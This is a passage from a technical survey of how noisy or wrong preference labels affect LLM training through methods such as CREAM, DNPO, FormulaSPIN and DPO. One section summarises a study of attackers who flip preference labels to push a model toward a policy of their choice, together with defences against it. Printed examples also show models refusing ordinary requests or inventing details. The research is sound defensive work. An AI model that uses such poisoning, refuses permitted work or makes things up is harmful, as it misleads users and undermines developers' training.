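Wang and colleagues tested how much of this gain comes from measuring agreement by replacing C with the best fixed value they could find. On Llama-3, the fixed value gave 81.29 after two rounds, so the measured rate accounts for most of the gain. On the weaker Llama-2, plain self-rewarding fell from 49.35 to 40.08, while a fixed value gave 49.95 and CREAM gave 50.51, so almost any softening of the labels would apparently have prevented the collapse. An outside reward model, helped by the benchmarks' answers, brought Llama-2 to 59.35, so the model's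 self-checks recovered little of the improvement possible with a good judge.

The average C in the first round, 0.39, is hard to explain because the derivation of CREAM never gives a C below one half. The derivation adds λ[L(m) + L(−m)] to the DPO loss L(m), which pulls the margin toward zero, and rescaling then gives C = (1 + λ)/(1 + 2λ). With C at 0.39, the loss was lowest at a margin of −0.45, so training pushed the policy slightly toward the answer it had ranked last.

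The low figure probably reflects how CREAM handles the first round. In that round the earlier model is its own reference, so its implicit rewards are all zero, and CREAM ranks by that model's plain probabilities instead. Because CREAM is then comparing two different quantities, their disagreement is a poor measure of label noise. The average score still rose by 1.5 points in that round, but probably not because the labels were better.

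### Agreement between two judges in one model

A model that can judge responses on request also has an implicit reward, so it can label a preference pair in two ways. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods during self-rewarding training of Mistral-7B. They disagreed on 49.5% of new pairs in the first round and 52.5% in the third.

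One would expect a disagreement rate this close to 50% if at least one judge were guessing. Two independent judges who were each right 70% of the time would disagree on only 42% of pairs. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the prompted judge may have improved since the earlier labels, or may have failed to improve as hoped. Improvement alone fits poorly with a rate so close to chance in every round.

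Their method, self-consistent internal rewards, trains the judges to agree and runs DPO only on pairs where they do. Let P be the preference distribution from the implicit reward and Q the one from the prompted judge. The consistency loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}} = \mathbb{1}[P>\tau]\big(\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\bar P)+H(Q)\big) + \mathbb{1}[Q>\tau]\big(\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,\bar Q)+H(P)\big)$$

Each half applies only when one judge's confidence exceeds the threshold τ, and it pulls the other judge toward that verdict. The bar marks the distribution that training treats as fixed. Penalising the entropy H keeps the judges from agreeing by both being undecided. The full loss is

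$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{1}[\text{the judges agree}]\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}}$$

Zhou and colleagues also correct for known biases. They average the prompted judge's verdicts over two question templates and both orders of the responses, and subtract a length penalty from both judges' scores. They report that three rounds with 4,000 prompts each improved the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 14% and outperformed ordinary self-rewarding.

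The two parts of the method partly work against each other. Agreement is a useful filter because the two judges may not both accept a wrong label. The consistency loss makes them more likely to both accept any label, since a confident mistake by one judge becomes the training target for the other. Zhou and colleagues found that the model also got better at judging responses, so the judges weren't simply learning to repeat each other's errors. But once training has directly raised the agreement rate, that rate no longer measures reliability.

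### Why agreement can be misleading

The calculation at the start of this section assumed that the judges' errors were independent, which is unlikely if they share the same parameters or are successive versions of a model. Suppose each judge is right on 70% of pairs, and the second copies the first on some share of them and decides independently on the rest.

| Share of verdicts copied | Pairs on which the judges agree | Label right when they agree |
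|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58% | 84% |
| 50% | 79% | 75% |
| 80% | 92% | 72% |
| 100% | 100% | 70% |

As the judges become more alike, they agree more often, but their agreement becomes weaker evidence. CREAM seems to be near the bottom of this table. In its second round, C was 0.92, although Wang and colleagues found that the model ranked at most 70% of pairs correctly. If that accuracy applied to the same pairs, the successive models would have made the same mistake on at least 22% of them. The loss allowed for a flip rate of only 8%.

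The problem is worse when the judges share a bias that affects a whole class of prompts. If both score long answers higher, they will agree on every pair in which the worse answer is much longer, and a filter based on agreement will keep those pairs. Source labels can create such a bias, since a policy that has learnt from one batch to avoid bullet points will agree with the next batch's labels for the same reason. An outside evaluator, such as the one the self-play method DNPO uses to relabel pairs, is less likely to have learnt this mistake.

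### When the judge changes with the policy

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, measured how good the judge has to be. They define self-reward fidelity as the share of the model's current answers on which its own verdict matches GPT-5's. In safety training, where verdicts are "safe" or "unsafe", Llama-3.1-8B started at 84.8% fidelity. Three rounds of self-rewarding raised its share of good answers, as judged by GPT-5, from 89.9% to 92.2%. Llama-3.2-3B started at 71.8% fidelity, and its share of good answers fell from 88.6% to 45.4% without outside interference.

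These models differ in more than fidelity, so Zhu and colleagues varied fidelity within a single model. They flipped some of Llama-3.1-8B's correct verdicts in the first round only. One copy of the model then kept judging its own answers as it learned. Another copy kept training on fresh answers, but the initial model, frozen, judged them. Both copies shared the same first update, so any later difference comes from the judge.

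| Fidelity in round 1 | Change in good answers over three rounds, changing judge | Change after round 1, changing judge | Change after round 1, frozen judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80.6% | +0.3 | −1.6 | −0.1 to 0 |
| 76.3% | −6.1 | −7.2 | −0.1 to 0 |
| 72.1% | −13.3 | −12.8 | −0.1 |
| 17.0% | −78.3 | −48.8 | −6.0 |

Bad labels did some harm by themselves, but most of the later damage occurred because updates to the policy also degraded the judge that would label the next round. At a fidelity of 72.1%, the model lost almost nothing after the first round if its judge stayed fixed. This raises a concern about CREAM and self-consistent internal rewards, in which the judge changes with the policy by design.

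Small changes to the training prompts could also start the decline. Zhu and colleagues tested one change that favoured prompts on which the model judged badly and another that added text which raised the model's scores without improving its answers. Llama-3.2-3B's share of good answers fell to 39.9% under the first and 32.1% under the second. CREAM ended with better results than plain self-rewarding for all four models under both changes, but it did not prevent the losses. Even on ordinary prompts, Llama-3.2-3B trained with CREAM ended at 56.4%, more than 30 points below where it started.

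Their remedy, Projection Decoupling Defense, limits how much each update can alter the judge. At the start of a round, it takes 16 fixed question–answer pairs and calculates which directions in parameter space would change the model's verdicts on them. If the columns of Q are an orthonormal basis for those directions and g is the gradient from preference training, the method uses

$$\hat g = g - \alpha\,QQ^{\top}g$$

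With the default α of 0.5, this halves the part of the update that would change those verdicts and leaves the rest unchanged. It needs no labels for the 16 pairs and adds about 2.4% to training time.

Under the altered prompts, the defence raised the share of good answers from plain self-rewarding models by 2.9 to 34.5 points after three rounds. On ordinary prompts, it raised Llama-3.2-3B's final figure from 45.4% to 84.4%, still below the starting point, and lowered the three stronger models' figures by only 0.2 to 0.3 points. A completely frozen judge did better on Llama-3.1-8B when prompts favoured its weak spots (87.7% against 85.2%) and worse on Qwen-2.5-7B (79.4% against 81.7%).

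The defence preserves the judge's existing verdicts, whether or not they are right. When Zhu and colleagues analysed what it removed during ordinary training of Llama-3.1-8B, 45% of the removed update would have brought the judge closer to GPT-5 and 40% would have moved it further away. Under the altered prompts, the shares were 15% and 76%. Separating the helpful part of the update from the harmful part would require correct labels, which the method doesn't use. A developer with source labels could take an equivalent precaution by having the base model judge every pair once, before training begins. The labels then couldn't corrupt the check, but the check would keep any bias the base model already has.

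Developers can use a small sample to test whether a model is fit to label its own data, rather than guessing. Zhu and colleagues estimated fidelity from samples that a stronger evaluator had labelled. With 32 answers, the estimates averaged 90.5% for a healthy model and 73.3% for a damaged one, with standard deviations of 3.0 and 4.3 points. This is enough to distinguish those two models, but not to distinguish a fidelity of 80.6% from one of 76.3%, between which training went from harmless to harmful. With 256 answers, the standard deviations fell to 1.1 and 1.7 points. The safe level of fidelity also differs between models, since Llama-3.2-3B stopped improving at about 75–77%.

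## How often the labels are wrong, and whether the errors are random

The views described so far disagree first about the errors in the labels. Averaging many pairs and correcting the loss for a flip rate both rely on the errors being random, meaning that the chance of a wrong label doesn't depend on the content of the prompt or the responses. Systematic errors do depend on the content, so the labels are repeatedly wrong for one kind of prompt or for one reason, and the model learns something false. The flip rate alone doesn't show which kind of error a dataset has. In the earlier example of factual and creative prompts, the labels were right for 70% of pairs overall but only 25% of the creative ones.

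### How often self-play labels are wrong

In *Dynamic Noise Preference Optimization*, Yang, Le and colleagues (2025) checked SPIN's assumption that the example response is always the better one. They trained Zephyr-7B with SPIN on UltraChat examples and had GPT-4o-mini compare the model's responses with the examples. In each round, about 30% of the model's responses scored at least as high as the examples. SPIN labels all of these as rejected, so Yang and colleagues describe this as 30% noise in the labels.

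The share of reversed pairs is probably lower than 30%, because that figure includes ties. When GPT-4o-mini compared responses from two differently trained models, 14–18% of the comparisons were ties. If ties were as common here, about 15% of the pairs would be tied and 15% reversed. The averaging formula would then leave 0.70 − 0.15 = 55% of the clean signal, compared with 40% if the full 30% were reversed.

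The judge also makes mistakes. It is prompted to score each response separately from 0 to 100, with no explanation, so a one-point difference can decide a comparison. If the judge picked the wrong response at random in 30% of pairs, the measured flip rate would be 30% even if every label were right. If it errs in 20% of pairs, a measured flip rate of 30% corresponds to a true rate of about 17%.

The examples that Yang and colleagues print show more about the type of error. One prompt asks for a review of a recently bought item of clothing, including its fit, fabric and care instructions. The example response is "I am incapable of purchasing clothes or reviewing them." After one round of SPIN, Zephyr-7B wrote a detailed review of a blue blouse. Yang and colleagues consider this the better response because the example response misreads the request. That is reasonable if the user wants a sample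 text, but a judge who puts honesty first might prefer the refusal, since the model never bought a blouse.

Another prompt asks about childhood visits to a science museum. The example response is again a refusal on the grounds that an AI can't experience things, while the model invents some memories. In a third case, the user asks for a paraphrase of a sentence, and the example just turns the request into a question. The failed paraphrase looks like an isolated mistake, but the two refusals have a common cause. If UltraChat often answers such requests this way, SPIN's labels favour refusal for a whole class of prompts.

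### What relabelling changed

Yang and colleagues' method, dynamic noise preference optimisation (DNPO), changes SPIN in two ways. One change is to relabel the pairs. From the second round onwards, GPT-4o-mini scores both responses in each pair, and the higher-scoring one becomes the chosen response. If the scores are equal, the chosen response stays the same.

The other change is meant to stop training from stalling. Yang and colleagues noticed that after the first round of SPIN, the model's new responses had almost the same log-probabilities as its old ones. They therefore add random noise to the reference model's logits for the rejected response. If z is a logit and h the reference model's last hidden state, the noisy logit is

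$$z' = z + \sigma\,\epsilon, \qquad \log \sigma = W h + b, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1)$$

Here σ is the size of the noise. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the margin and the policy to increase it, with a penalty that keeps σ from growing too much. Suppose a pair has a margin of 2 and λ is 0.1. If the noise lowers the reference model's log-probability of the rejected response by 10, the margin drops to 1, and the pair's weight in the gradient rises from 0.12 to 0.27.

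Yang and colleagues attribute the stalling to a large initial gap between the two responses' log-probabilities, which they say leaves little loss to reduce. This can't be right for SPIN's loss, because every margin is zero at the start of a round. The noise may still help by keeping pairs influential for longer, but it does this for reversed pairs too.

They tested the two changes separately on Zephyr-7B and also tried fixed-size noise, which needs no training. The table shows average scores on six benchmarks, in per cent.

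| Round | SPIN | With relabelling | With trained noise | With both | With fixed noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.0 | 59.7 | 60.2 | 60.4 | 59.6 |
| 2 | 58.6 | 59.6 | 59.8 | 60.4 | 59.4 |
| 3 | 58.6 | 58.8 | 59.2 | 59.5 | 58.7 |

On average, the trained noise helped more than relabelling in all three rounds, although Yang and colleagues say that relabelling had the larger effect in round 2. Relabelling added 0.2 to 1.0 points, and fixed noise, which contains no information about which response is better, added 0.1 to 0.8. About four fifths of the gain from relabelling in round 2 came from GSM8K, where plain SPIN had just lost four points.

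If GPT-4o-mini was right about the 30%, correcting those labels made surprisingly little difference. The errors may have been mostly random or mostly ties, in which case they had already averaged out. Or GPT-4o-mini may have introduced about as many errors as it removed, which would fit the delta learning result, where GPT-4o's labels brought no overall gain over the size rule. The harm may also not have shown up on the benchmarks, which consist of school mathematics and multiple-choice questions, because a model that wrongly refuses to write a clothing review can do well on both.

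GPT-4o-mini preferred DNPO's responses to SPIN's by 57.5% to 28.1% in the third round, but it had also supplied the training labels. Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which may share its preference for detailed answers. One of their printed examples suggests that this preference can reward invented details. When a user asked for a description of the wooden box that a wine came in, the SPIN model replied that it didn't have the details. The DNPO model made up the box's measurements, hinged lid and felt lining, and Yang and colleagues list its response as the better one. Relabelling seems here to have replaced a systematic preference for refusing with one for making things up, though a few examples can't establish how common this is.

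Relabelling also removes the main advantage of source labels, which is that they don't require a judge. DNPO needs a stronger outside model to score every pair in every round, and a developer who can pay for that scoring can already get ordinary judged data.

### When the label rewards matching the example

Label errors are easier to identify where a computer can check the answers. *Formula SPIN* (Xie, July 2026) applied self-play to spreadsheet formulas. The model receives a table and a question and writes a formula to compute the answer. Training treats the dataset's formula as the chosen response and the model's as the rejected one.

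In each round, 15–20% of the model's formulas gave the same result as the dataset's formula but were written differently. For example, the dataset might have SUM(A1:A5) where the model wrote A1+A2+A3+A4+A5. SPIN treats these formulas the same way as ones that compute the wrong number.

These ties make up a larger share of the pairs that affect training than of all pairs, because a pair has no gradient if the model reproduces the dataset's formula exactly. In the first round of Xie's breakdown, after some filtering, 71.4% of the model's formulas were exact copies, 12.5% gave the right result in another form, 11.5% gave a wrong result and 4.6% didn't run. So about 44% of the pairs that could change the policy were tied on correctness. By the fourth round, the share had risen to 51%, because the model made fewer real mistakes.

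Xie attributes SPIN's problems on this task to contradictory gradients, since the same formula may be chosen in one pair and rejected in another. But when two forms of a formula are each chosen over the other equally often, the gradients roughly cancel, much as random errors do. SPIN has a lasting effect when the dataset uses a form more often than the model does, because it then pushes the model towards that form whether or not it is good. Xie inspected 500 of the dataset's formulas and found that 18.3% could be shorter or more idiomatic, so SPIN pushes the model towards some poor forms.

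FormulaSPIN runs both formulas on the table and weights the pair by the outcome:

- If the model's formula is an exact copy or doesn't run, the pair has a weight of 0.
- If it gives a different result from the dataset's formula, the pair has a weight of 1.
- If it gives the same result in another form, the pair has a small weight, equal to 0.25 times the share of such pairs among all pairs with a positive weight or a wrong result.

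Xie trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for four rounds on a benchmark of about 70,000 questions. After supervised fine-tuning, the model's formula matched the dataset's exactly on 68.2% of test questions and gave the right result on 81.1%. The table compares ways of treating formulas that give the right result but are written differently from the dataset's.

| Weight on same result, different form | Exact match | Right result |
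|---|---|---|
| Full weight (plain SPIN) | 70.6 | 82.4 |
| 0 | 70.1 | 86.9 |
| 0.10 | 72.3 | 85.4 |
| Adaptive (FormulaSPIN) | 74.9 | 87.1 |

With zero weight on the tied pairs, the model got the right result 4.5 points more often than with plain SPIN and came within 0.2 points of the full method. The labels on those pairs therefore contributed almost nothing to correctness, and the model mainly learned the dataset's style from them. Plain SPIN also trains on formulas that don't run, which may explain part of the gap. Its exact-match score peaked at 71.9% in the second round and then fell, while FormulaSPIN's rose in every round.

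The adaptive weight is less convincing. By Xie's counts, it stays between 0.13 and 0.14, so it is nearly constant. It is hard to see why that should beat a fixed weight of 0.10 by 2.6 points on exact match. Some of the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

The execution check assumes the dataset's formula is correct, so it can't find examples where that formula gives the wrong result. It also uses only one table, so it can miss mistakes that don't change the result on that table. Suppose the question is about the highest sales among premium products, but the model's formula doesn't filter for premium products. If the best-selling product happens to be premium, both formulas give the same result, and the check classifies the mistake as a difference in style. Even so, the check is more reliable than asking a language model which formula is better, and it needs no further labels.

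For comparison, Xie also built a judged dataset. Xie chose the dataset's formula whenever the two formulas gave different results, and had GPT-4.1 pick the better one when the results were the same, on grounds such as brevity and readability. GPT-4.1 preferred the model's formula in 28.8% of all pairs. This is close to the 30% from DNPO, but the errors are of a different kind because the two formulas in each of these pairs are equally correct.

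### One label for several criteria

A label can also mislead when each response is better in a different way. *Learning from Noisy Preferences* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in image generation. People judge a picture by its beauty, detail and fit to the prompt, but a preference dataset records only which picture won overall. The winner may be worse on some of these criteria. Liu and colleagues show that reducing several criteria to one label produces conflicting gradients.

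Suppose the three criteria are independent, each picture in a pair is equally likely to win on each criterion, and the label goes to the picture that wins on at least two. Every label is then right overall. But for any single criterion, the label favours the worse picture in 25% of pairs, because that picture wins on the other two criteria. All three criteria agree in only 25% of pairs.

Liu and colleagues' method, Semi-DPO, first trains a model on the pairs where all the criteria favour the same image. According to the project page for *Learning from Noisy Preferences*, it finds these pairs by checking whether several reward models agree. The trained model then labels the remaining pairs and continues training on those labels. A diffusion model turns noise into a picture over many steps, and the new labels can differ from step to step. Liu and colleagues report better alignment with human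 preferences than earlier methods, without new human labels. Training on its own labels may lead the model to repeat its mistakes, although the first stage gives it cleaner labels to learn from.

The original labels in this study came from people who looked at the pictures, so using a judge doesn't remove the problem. Labelling responses by their source may make it worse. Human labellers favour beauty in some pairs and accuracy in others, so the conflicts partly cancel. But if the preferred source is consistently more accurate and the other consistently more polite, the less polite response is chosen every time, and the model learns to be less polite.

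### The same number of flips, placed differently

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, October 2026) measures how much worse systematic errors are than random ones at the same flip rate. It studies an attacker who can flip up to K of a dataset's N labels and selects them to push the model towards a policy of the attacker's choice.

Their theory, like that of robust DPO, covers only log-linear policies, which put trainable weights on a fixed list of features, ψ(x, y). In that case, flipping a pair's label changes its gradient by a vector that stays the same throughout training. The length of that vector,

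$$s_i = \beta\,\lVert \psi(x_i, y_i^+) - \psi(x_i, y_i^-) \rVert$$

measures how much a flip could matter. Swapping the two responses doesn't change s, so a developer can calculate it without knowing whether the label is right. The defence, Trim-K, removes the K pairs with the largest s before training. A softer version keeps them with reduced weights.

Yang and colleagues prove that, wherever the attacker places up to K flips, the average gradient after trimming differs from the gradient of the full clean dataset by at most

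$$\frac{1}{N}\Big(K\delta + \sum_{j=1}^{K} s_{(j)}\Big) + \frac{K\delta}{N-K}$$

where s₍ⱼ₎ is the j-th largest value of s and δ is the largest value that remains after trimming. The first part covers the good pairs that trimming removes, and the second covers flips that survive it. If training stays within a bounded region, a limit on the final policy's distance from the clean one follows.

The bound doesn't show that trimming helps. Without any defence, K flips can change the average gradient by at most the sum of the K largest values of s, divided by N, and this limit is always smaller than the bound above. For example, if N is 100, K is 10, the ten largest values of s are 1 and the next largest is 0.5, then the limit is 0.10 without trimming and 0.21 with it. Yang and colleagues accept that their guarantees don't rank the methods. The guarantees also fail if K is smaller than the true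 number of flips.

In their experiments, Yang and colleagues took 160,000 pairs from a dataset of Reddit preferences and represented each response by 384 features from a frozen text encoder. They flipped 30% of the labels in three ways: at random, on the pairs with the largest s, and to steer training towards a policy roughly opposite to the one trained on clean labels. The table shows the KL divergence between the policy trained on clean labels and the policy trained on flipped ones, so lower is better. The penalty in the last two rows discourages the weights from moving away from the reference model's.

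| Method | Random flips | Flips with largest s | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Robust DPO | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Dr. DPO | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| Trim-K | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |

With the same number of wrong labels, targeted flips moved plain DPO about seven times as far from the clean policy as random flips did. Robust DPO, given the correct flip rate of 0.3, was by far the best method against random flips but the worst against targeted ones, because its correction enlarges whatever direction the labels favour on average. This is strong evidence that a developer should know the type of error before correcting for its rate.

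Trimming worked very well against the attack it was built for, but made targeted flips slightly more harmful. It removed only 42% of the targeted pairs, and it also removed good pairs. Most of the protection against targeted flips came from the penalty, but it also kept the model further from the clean policy when flips were random. In smaller experiments on three datasets, methods with the penalty did worse than plain DPO when only 5% of labels were flipped.

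Language models are not log-linear when developers train all of their parameters. The effect of a flip then changes during training, so a ranking made beforehand can become outdated, and the loss no longer has the bowl shape that the proofs require. The KL divergence also measures distance from the clean policy rather than response quality.

Nobody chooses the errors in source labels to do harm, so they should usually do less damage than a targeted attack. But they are probably more harmful than random flips, because the refusals in UltraChat and the formulas in Xie's dataset both follow a pattern.

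### What would settle the question

An audit of source-labelled pairs could settle much of this disagreement. The judges should be independent of both sources and of the model being trained, and at least some should be people. They should see the responses in random order, without knowing where each came from, and be able to declare a tie. Mathematics and code problems with checkable answers could be used to estimate the judges' error rate, although that rate may differ on open-ended prompts.

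The audit should then report the error rate for each kind of prompt and each obvious difference between the responses, such as length, layout or refusal. This takes more pairs than estimating a single overall rate, but ten topics with 100 pairs each would need only 1,000. With 100 pairs, an error rate near 30% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points, which is precise enough to find topics where most labels are wrong.

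A training experiment could then test whether the pattern of errors matters. A developer would take a set of pairs with trusted labels and train two models, one on the source labels and one on the trusted labels after flipping some at random to match the share of source labels that are wrong. Ties would be treated alike in both sets. If the two models perform equally well on every topic, the source errors are random for practical purposes, and averaging or a correction like robust DPO is a reasonable choice. If the first model does worse on particular topics, the developer needs to change the sources, remove those prompts or have a judge label them.

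## Whether the gain comes from the comparison or from the chosen response

The views also part on what the model learns from a pair. Delta learning attributes the gain to the difference between the two responses, so even a poor response is useful if a developer pairs it with a worse one. Other researchers attribute most of the gain to the quality of the chosen response, which would make DPO an indirect form of imitation. The two accounts disagree about which pairs are harmful:

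| Chosen over rejected | If the comparison teaches | If the chosen response teaches |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent over equally excellent | No useful signal | Helps |
| Poor over worse | Helps | Harms |
| Fair over excellent | Harms | Helps if "fair" beats the model's own answers |

If the gain comes from the chosen response, a source rule only has to supply good chosen responses, and it hardly matters whether they are better than the rejected ones. SFT on the chosen responses might then do as well as DPO.

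### What the ratio between two sources implies

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, argue for the second account. They suppose that one source writes the chosen responses and another independently writes the rejected ones. This fits source labels better than judged pairs, because a judge picks the chosen response after seeing both. If π_c and π_r are the two sources' distributions, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is

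$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_c(y \mid x)}{\pi_r(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If β is 1 and the reference model writes the rejected responses, the policy comes to match the source of the chosen responses, as in one round of self-play fine-tuning. Pan and colleagues conclude that one can't reasonably expect the trained model to write much better responses than the chosen ones.

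But with other sources the same formula supports delta learning. Suppose answers are good, fair or poor, and the student already writes better ones than both sources:

| | Good | Fair | Poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected source | 10% | 50% | 40% |
| Chosen source | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| Student before training | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Student after DPO, β = 1 | 48% | 40% | 12% |

SFT on the chosen source would lower the student's share of good answers towards 20%. DPO raises it to 48%, because the chosen source produces good answers twice as often as the rejected source. At β = 0.1 the formula gives over 99%, though real training stops long before that.

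Pan and colleagues also prove that DPO can't change the probability of a good response that never appears in the data. Their proof gives every response its own adjustable score, but a real network shares its parameters across responses, so training can also change the probability of responses outside the data. In the delta learning test with section headings, for instance, the model wrote far more headings than any training response contained.

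### When DPO turns into imitation

Their other theorem concerns a form of self-play in which the chosen responses stay fixed and the current policy keeps writing fresh rejected ones. While margins are small, every pair has a weight of about one half, so the average push has two parts: half the gradient that raises the chosen responses and half the gradient that lowers the policy's own samples. The second part vanishes on average, because the probabilities of all responses always add up to 1:

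$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big] = \sum_y \nabla \pi(y \mid x) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

What remains is SFT on the chosen responses, plus a KL penalty that appears at the next level of approximation:

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} \approx \frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla\left(-\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi(y^+ \mid x)\big] + \frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\right)$$

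The gradients from the rejected responses cancel only if those responses are sampled from the current policy. If the set of rejected responses is fixed, the gradients stop cancelling once the policy moves away from the model that generated the set. The approximation also holds only while margins are small.

### Changing one side of the pair at a time

To test the theory, Pan and colleagues collected five responses to each prompt and ranked them with a reward model. They ran DPO on Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the starting model Geng and colleagues used for delta learning. The table gives averages over three runs with 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts. "Fresh rejects" means the policy generated the rejected responses during training.

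| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | MMLU | IFEval | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7 | 62.1 | 74.3 | 46.8 | 76.8 |
| DPO, best over worst | 36.5 | 64.8 | 77.4 | 62.2 | 80.4 |
| DPO, best over second best | 33.6 | 62.5 | 76.0 | 58.7 | 79.0 |
| DPO, second best over worst | 30.9 | 63.7 | 77.0 | 61.3 | 79.5 |
| DPO, fourth best over worst | 25.8 | 61.4 | 76.5 | 56.1 | 79.3 |
| DPO, best over fresh rejects | 37.6 | 62.0 | 74.5 | 58.0 | 79.7 |
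| SFT on best | 35.8 | 61.6 | 74.1 | 57.1 | 79.5 |

Replacing the worst rejected response with the second best lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score by only 2.9 points, while replacing the best chosen response with the fourth best lowered it by 10.7. DPO with fresh rejected responses scored within two points of SFT on every benchmark, as the theorem predicts.

The rejected responses still helped. SFT nearly matched best-over-worst DPO on AlpacaEval 2, but it was 3.2 points behind on MMLU, 3.3 on IFEval and 5.1 on TruthfulQA. On IFEval, SFT on the best responses gained nothing, while DPO gained at least 1.5 points from every pairing in the table that kept the rejected response fixed. With a smaller dataset, Open Assistant 2, however, every method lowered the IFEval score.

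Changing one response in a pair also changes the reward gap between the two, so Pan and colleagues ran a further experiment to separate the effect of the gap from that of the chosen response. When they held the gap nearly constant, raising the chosen responses' average reward by 2.2 points added 8.7 points on AlpacaEval 2. When they held the chosen responses constant, widening the gap by 1.6 reward points added 1.4 points on AlpacaEval 2, and in a second comparison widening it by 3.2 added 0.8.

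*AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a study of how to build preference datasets, found much the same with Tülu-3-8B-SFT and a different judge, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which scored responses from 17 models on a scale from 0 to 9. Training on pairs whose chosen response scored at least 8 beat training on pairs whose chosen response scored 6 or less by 9.35 points on average, with a similar spread of gaps between chosen and rejected scores in both sets. A gap of 2 or 3 worked best, beating a gap of 1 by 1.29 points and gaps of 4 or more by 5.42, so making the rejected response much worse did not help.

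Both studies are good evidence that a developer with a judge should prefer excellent chosen responses. They are weaker evidence about the effect of wrong labels, because the judge's scores determined every label. Even when the gap was narrow, the judge had scored the chosen response higher than the rejected one.

### When each side has its own source

He and colleagues also tested what happens when the source of a response determines whether it is chosen, as it does with a source label. In one dataset, high-scoring responses from other models were always chosen over low-scoring responses from Tülu itself, as in self-play. A second dataset did the reverse, with Tülu's high-scoring responses always chosen over other models' low-scoring ones. In a third, Tülu's responses were paired with other models' responses, and the chosen response was selected by score.

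| Training data | Arena-Hard | WildBench | LiveBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 13.8 | 12.5 | 24.3 | 16.9 |
| Either source chosen | 34.7 | 28.0 | 25.5 | 29.4 |
| Tülu always chosen | 27.6 | 22.0 | 20.5 | 23.4 |
| Tülu always rejected | 15.9 | 12.4 | 19.3 | 15.9 |

When the model's own responses were always the rejected ones, its average ended lower than it started, even though the judge agreed with every label and the chosen responses were good. Neither account predicts this result. He et al. suggest that the model learns a shortcut when one side of each pair always comes from the same source, and that constantly suppressing the model's own outputs destabilises training.

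Yet DPO with fresh rejects also used outside responses as chosen and Tülu's own as rejected, and there the model improved greatly. The difference is probably due to when Tülu wrote the rejected responses. When rejects are sampled fresh from the current policy, their contributions to the gradient cancel on average, so training resembles SFT and its updates weaken as the policy approaches the chosen source. With fixed rejects from the starting model, a small β can make the policy overshoot the chosen source, as in self-play fine-tuning, and produce text that neither the chosen source nor the starting model would write. This explanation is only a conjecture, because the two studies also used different prompts and settings.

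Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, varied the source of the rejected responses in code and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. Their students were Qwen2.5 models of 7B to 72B parameters. For code, they trained each student with SFT on 75,752 GPT-4o responses, then with DPO on 24,248 new prompts. Every chosen response was a GPT-4o solution that passed its tests, and every rejected response failed at least one, so almost no pairs were reversed or tied.

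On code tasks, in all 18 pairings of a student with a smaller model, the student performed better when the rejected responses came from the smaller model than when they were the student's own wrong answers. For the 14B student, replacing its own rejected responses with those of a 1B Llama model raised the average success rate from 59.73% to 63.28%, and mixtures of the two gave rates in between. So changing only the rejected responses can shift the success rate by several points, even when all the chosen responses are correct.

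Cai and colleagues explain this with a simplified, linear model of DPO. They compare each rejected response with a baseline reject, and measure how far the replacement moves the first training step towards better task performance. Let a be the average size of this movement and c the share of it that points the wrong way. The net benefit is

$$\kappa = a\,(1 - 2c)$$

This has the same form as the 1 − 2ε of the averaging argument, except that large movements count more than small ones. Suppose a task asks for the largest number in a list. A program that returns the smallest number contrasts clearly with the right solution. One that returns the larger of zero and the largest number is wrong only when all the numbers are negative, so most of the pair's gradient cancels. After SFT, a student's own errors tend to be near misses like this. The formula covers only short training, and nobody can measure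 a and c directly.

Experiments tested what the rejected response has to contain. Rejected responses taken from other prompts worked better than random gibberish of the same length, even when their code tokens were shuffled. Gibberish improved results little more than further training on the chosen responses did. A shuffled answer to another question can't show the student which mistake to avoid, so part of the gain comes neither from comparing a good solution with a bad one nor from plain imitation. Rejected responses to which the reference model assigned lower probability also worked better (63.14% against 61.88% for a 1.5B source), possibly because they share fewer features with the chosen response and so lower its probability less.

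These results are consistent with Pan and colleagues' claim that the rejected response need not be close in quality to the chosen one. They differ from that work on how much the rejected response matters, but a difference of 3.5 points is still smaller than the effect of the chosen response on AlpacaEval 2.

### Using comparisons to repair the examples

If most of the gain comes from the chosen response, a developer might use comparisons to find better examples rather than to train on pairs. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) tested this in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, using examples and comparisons that both contained many errors.

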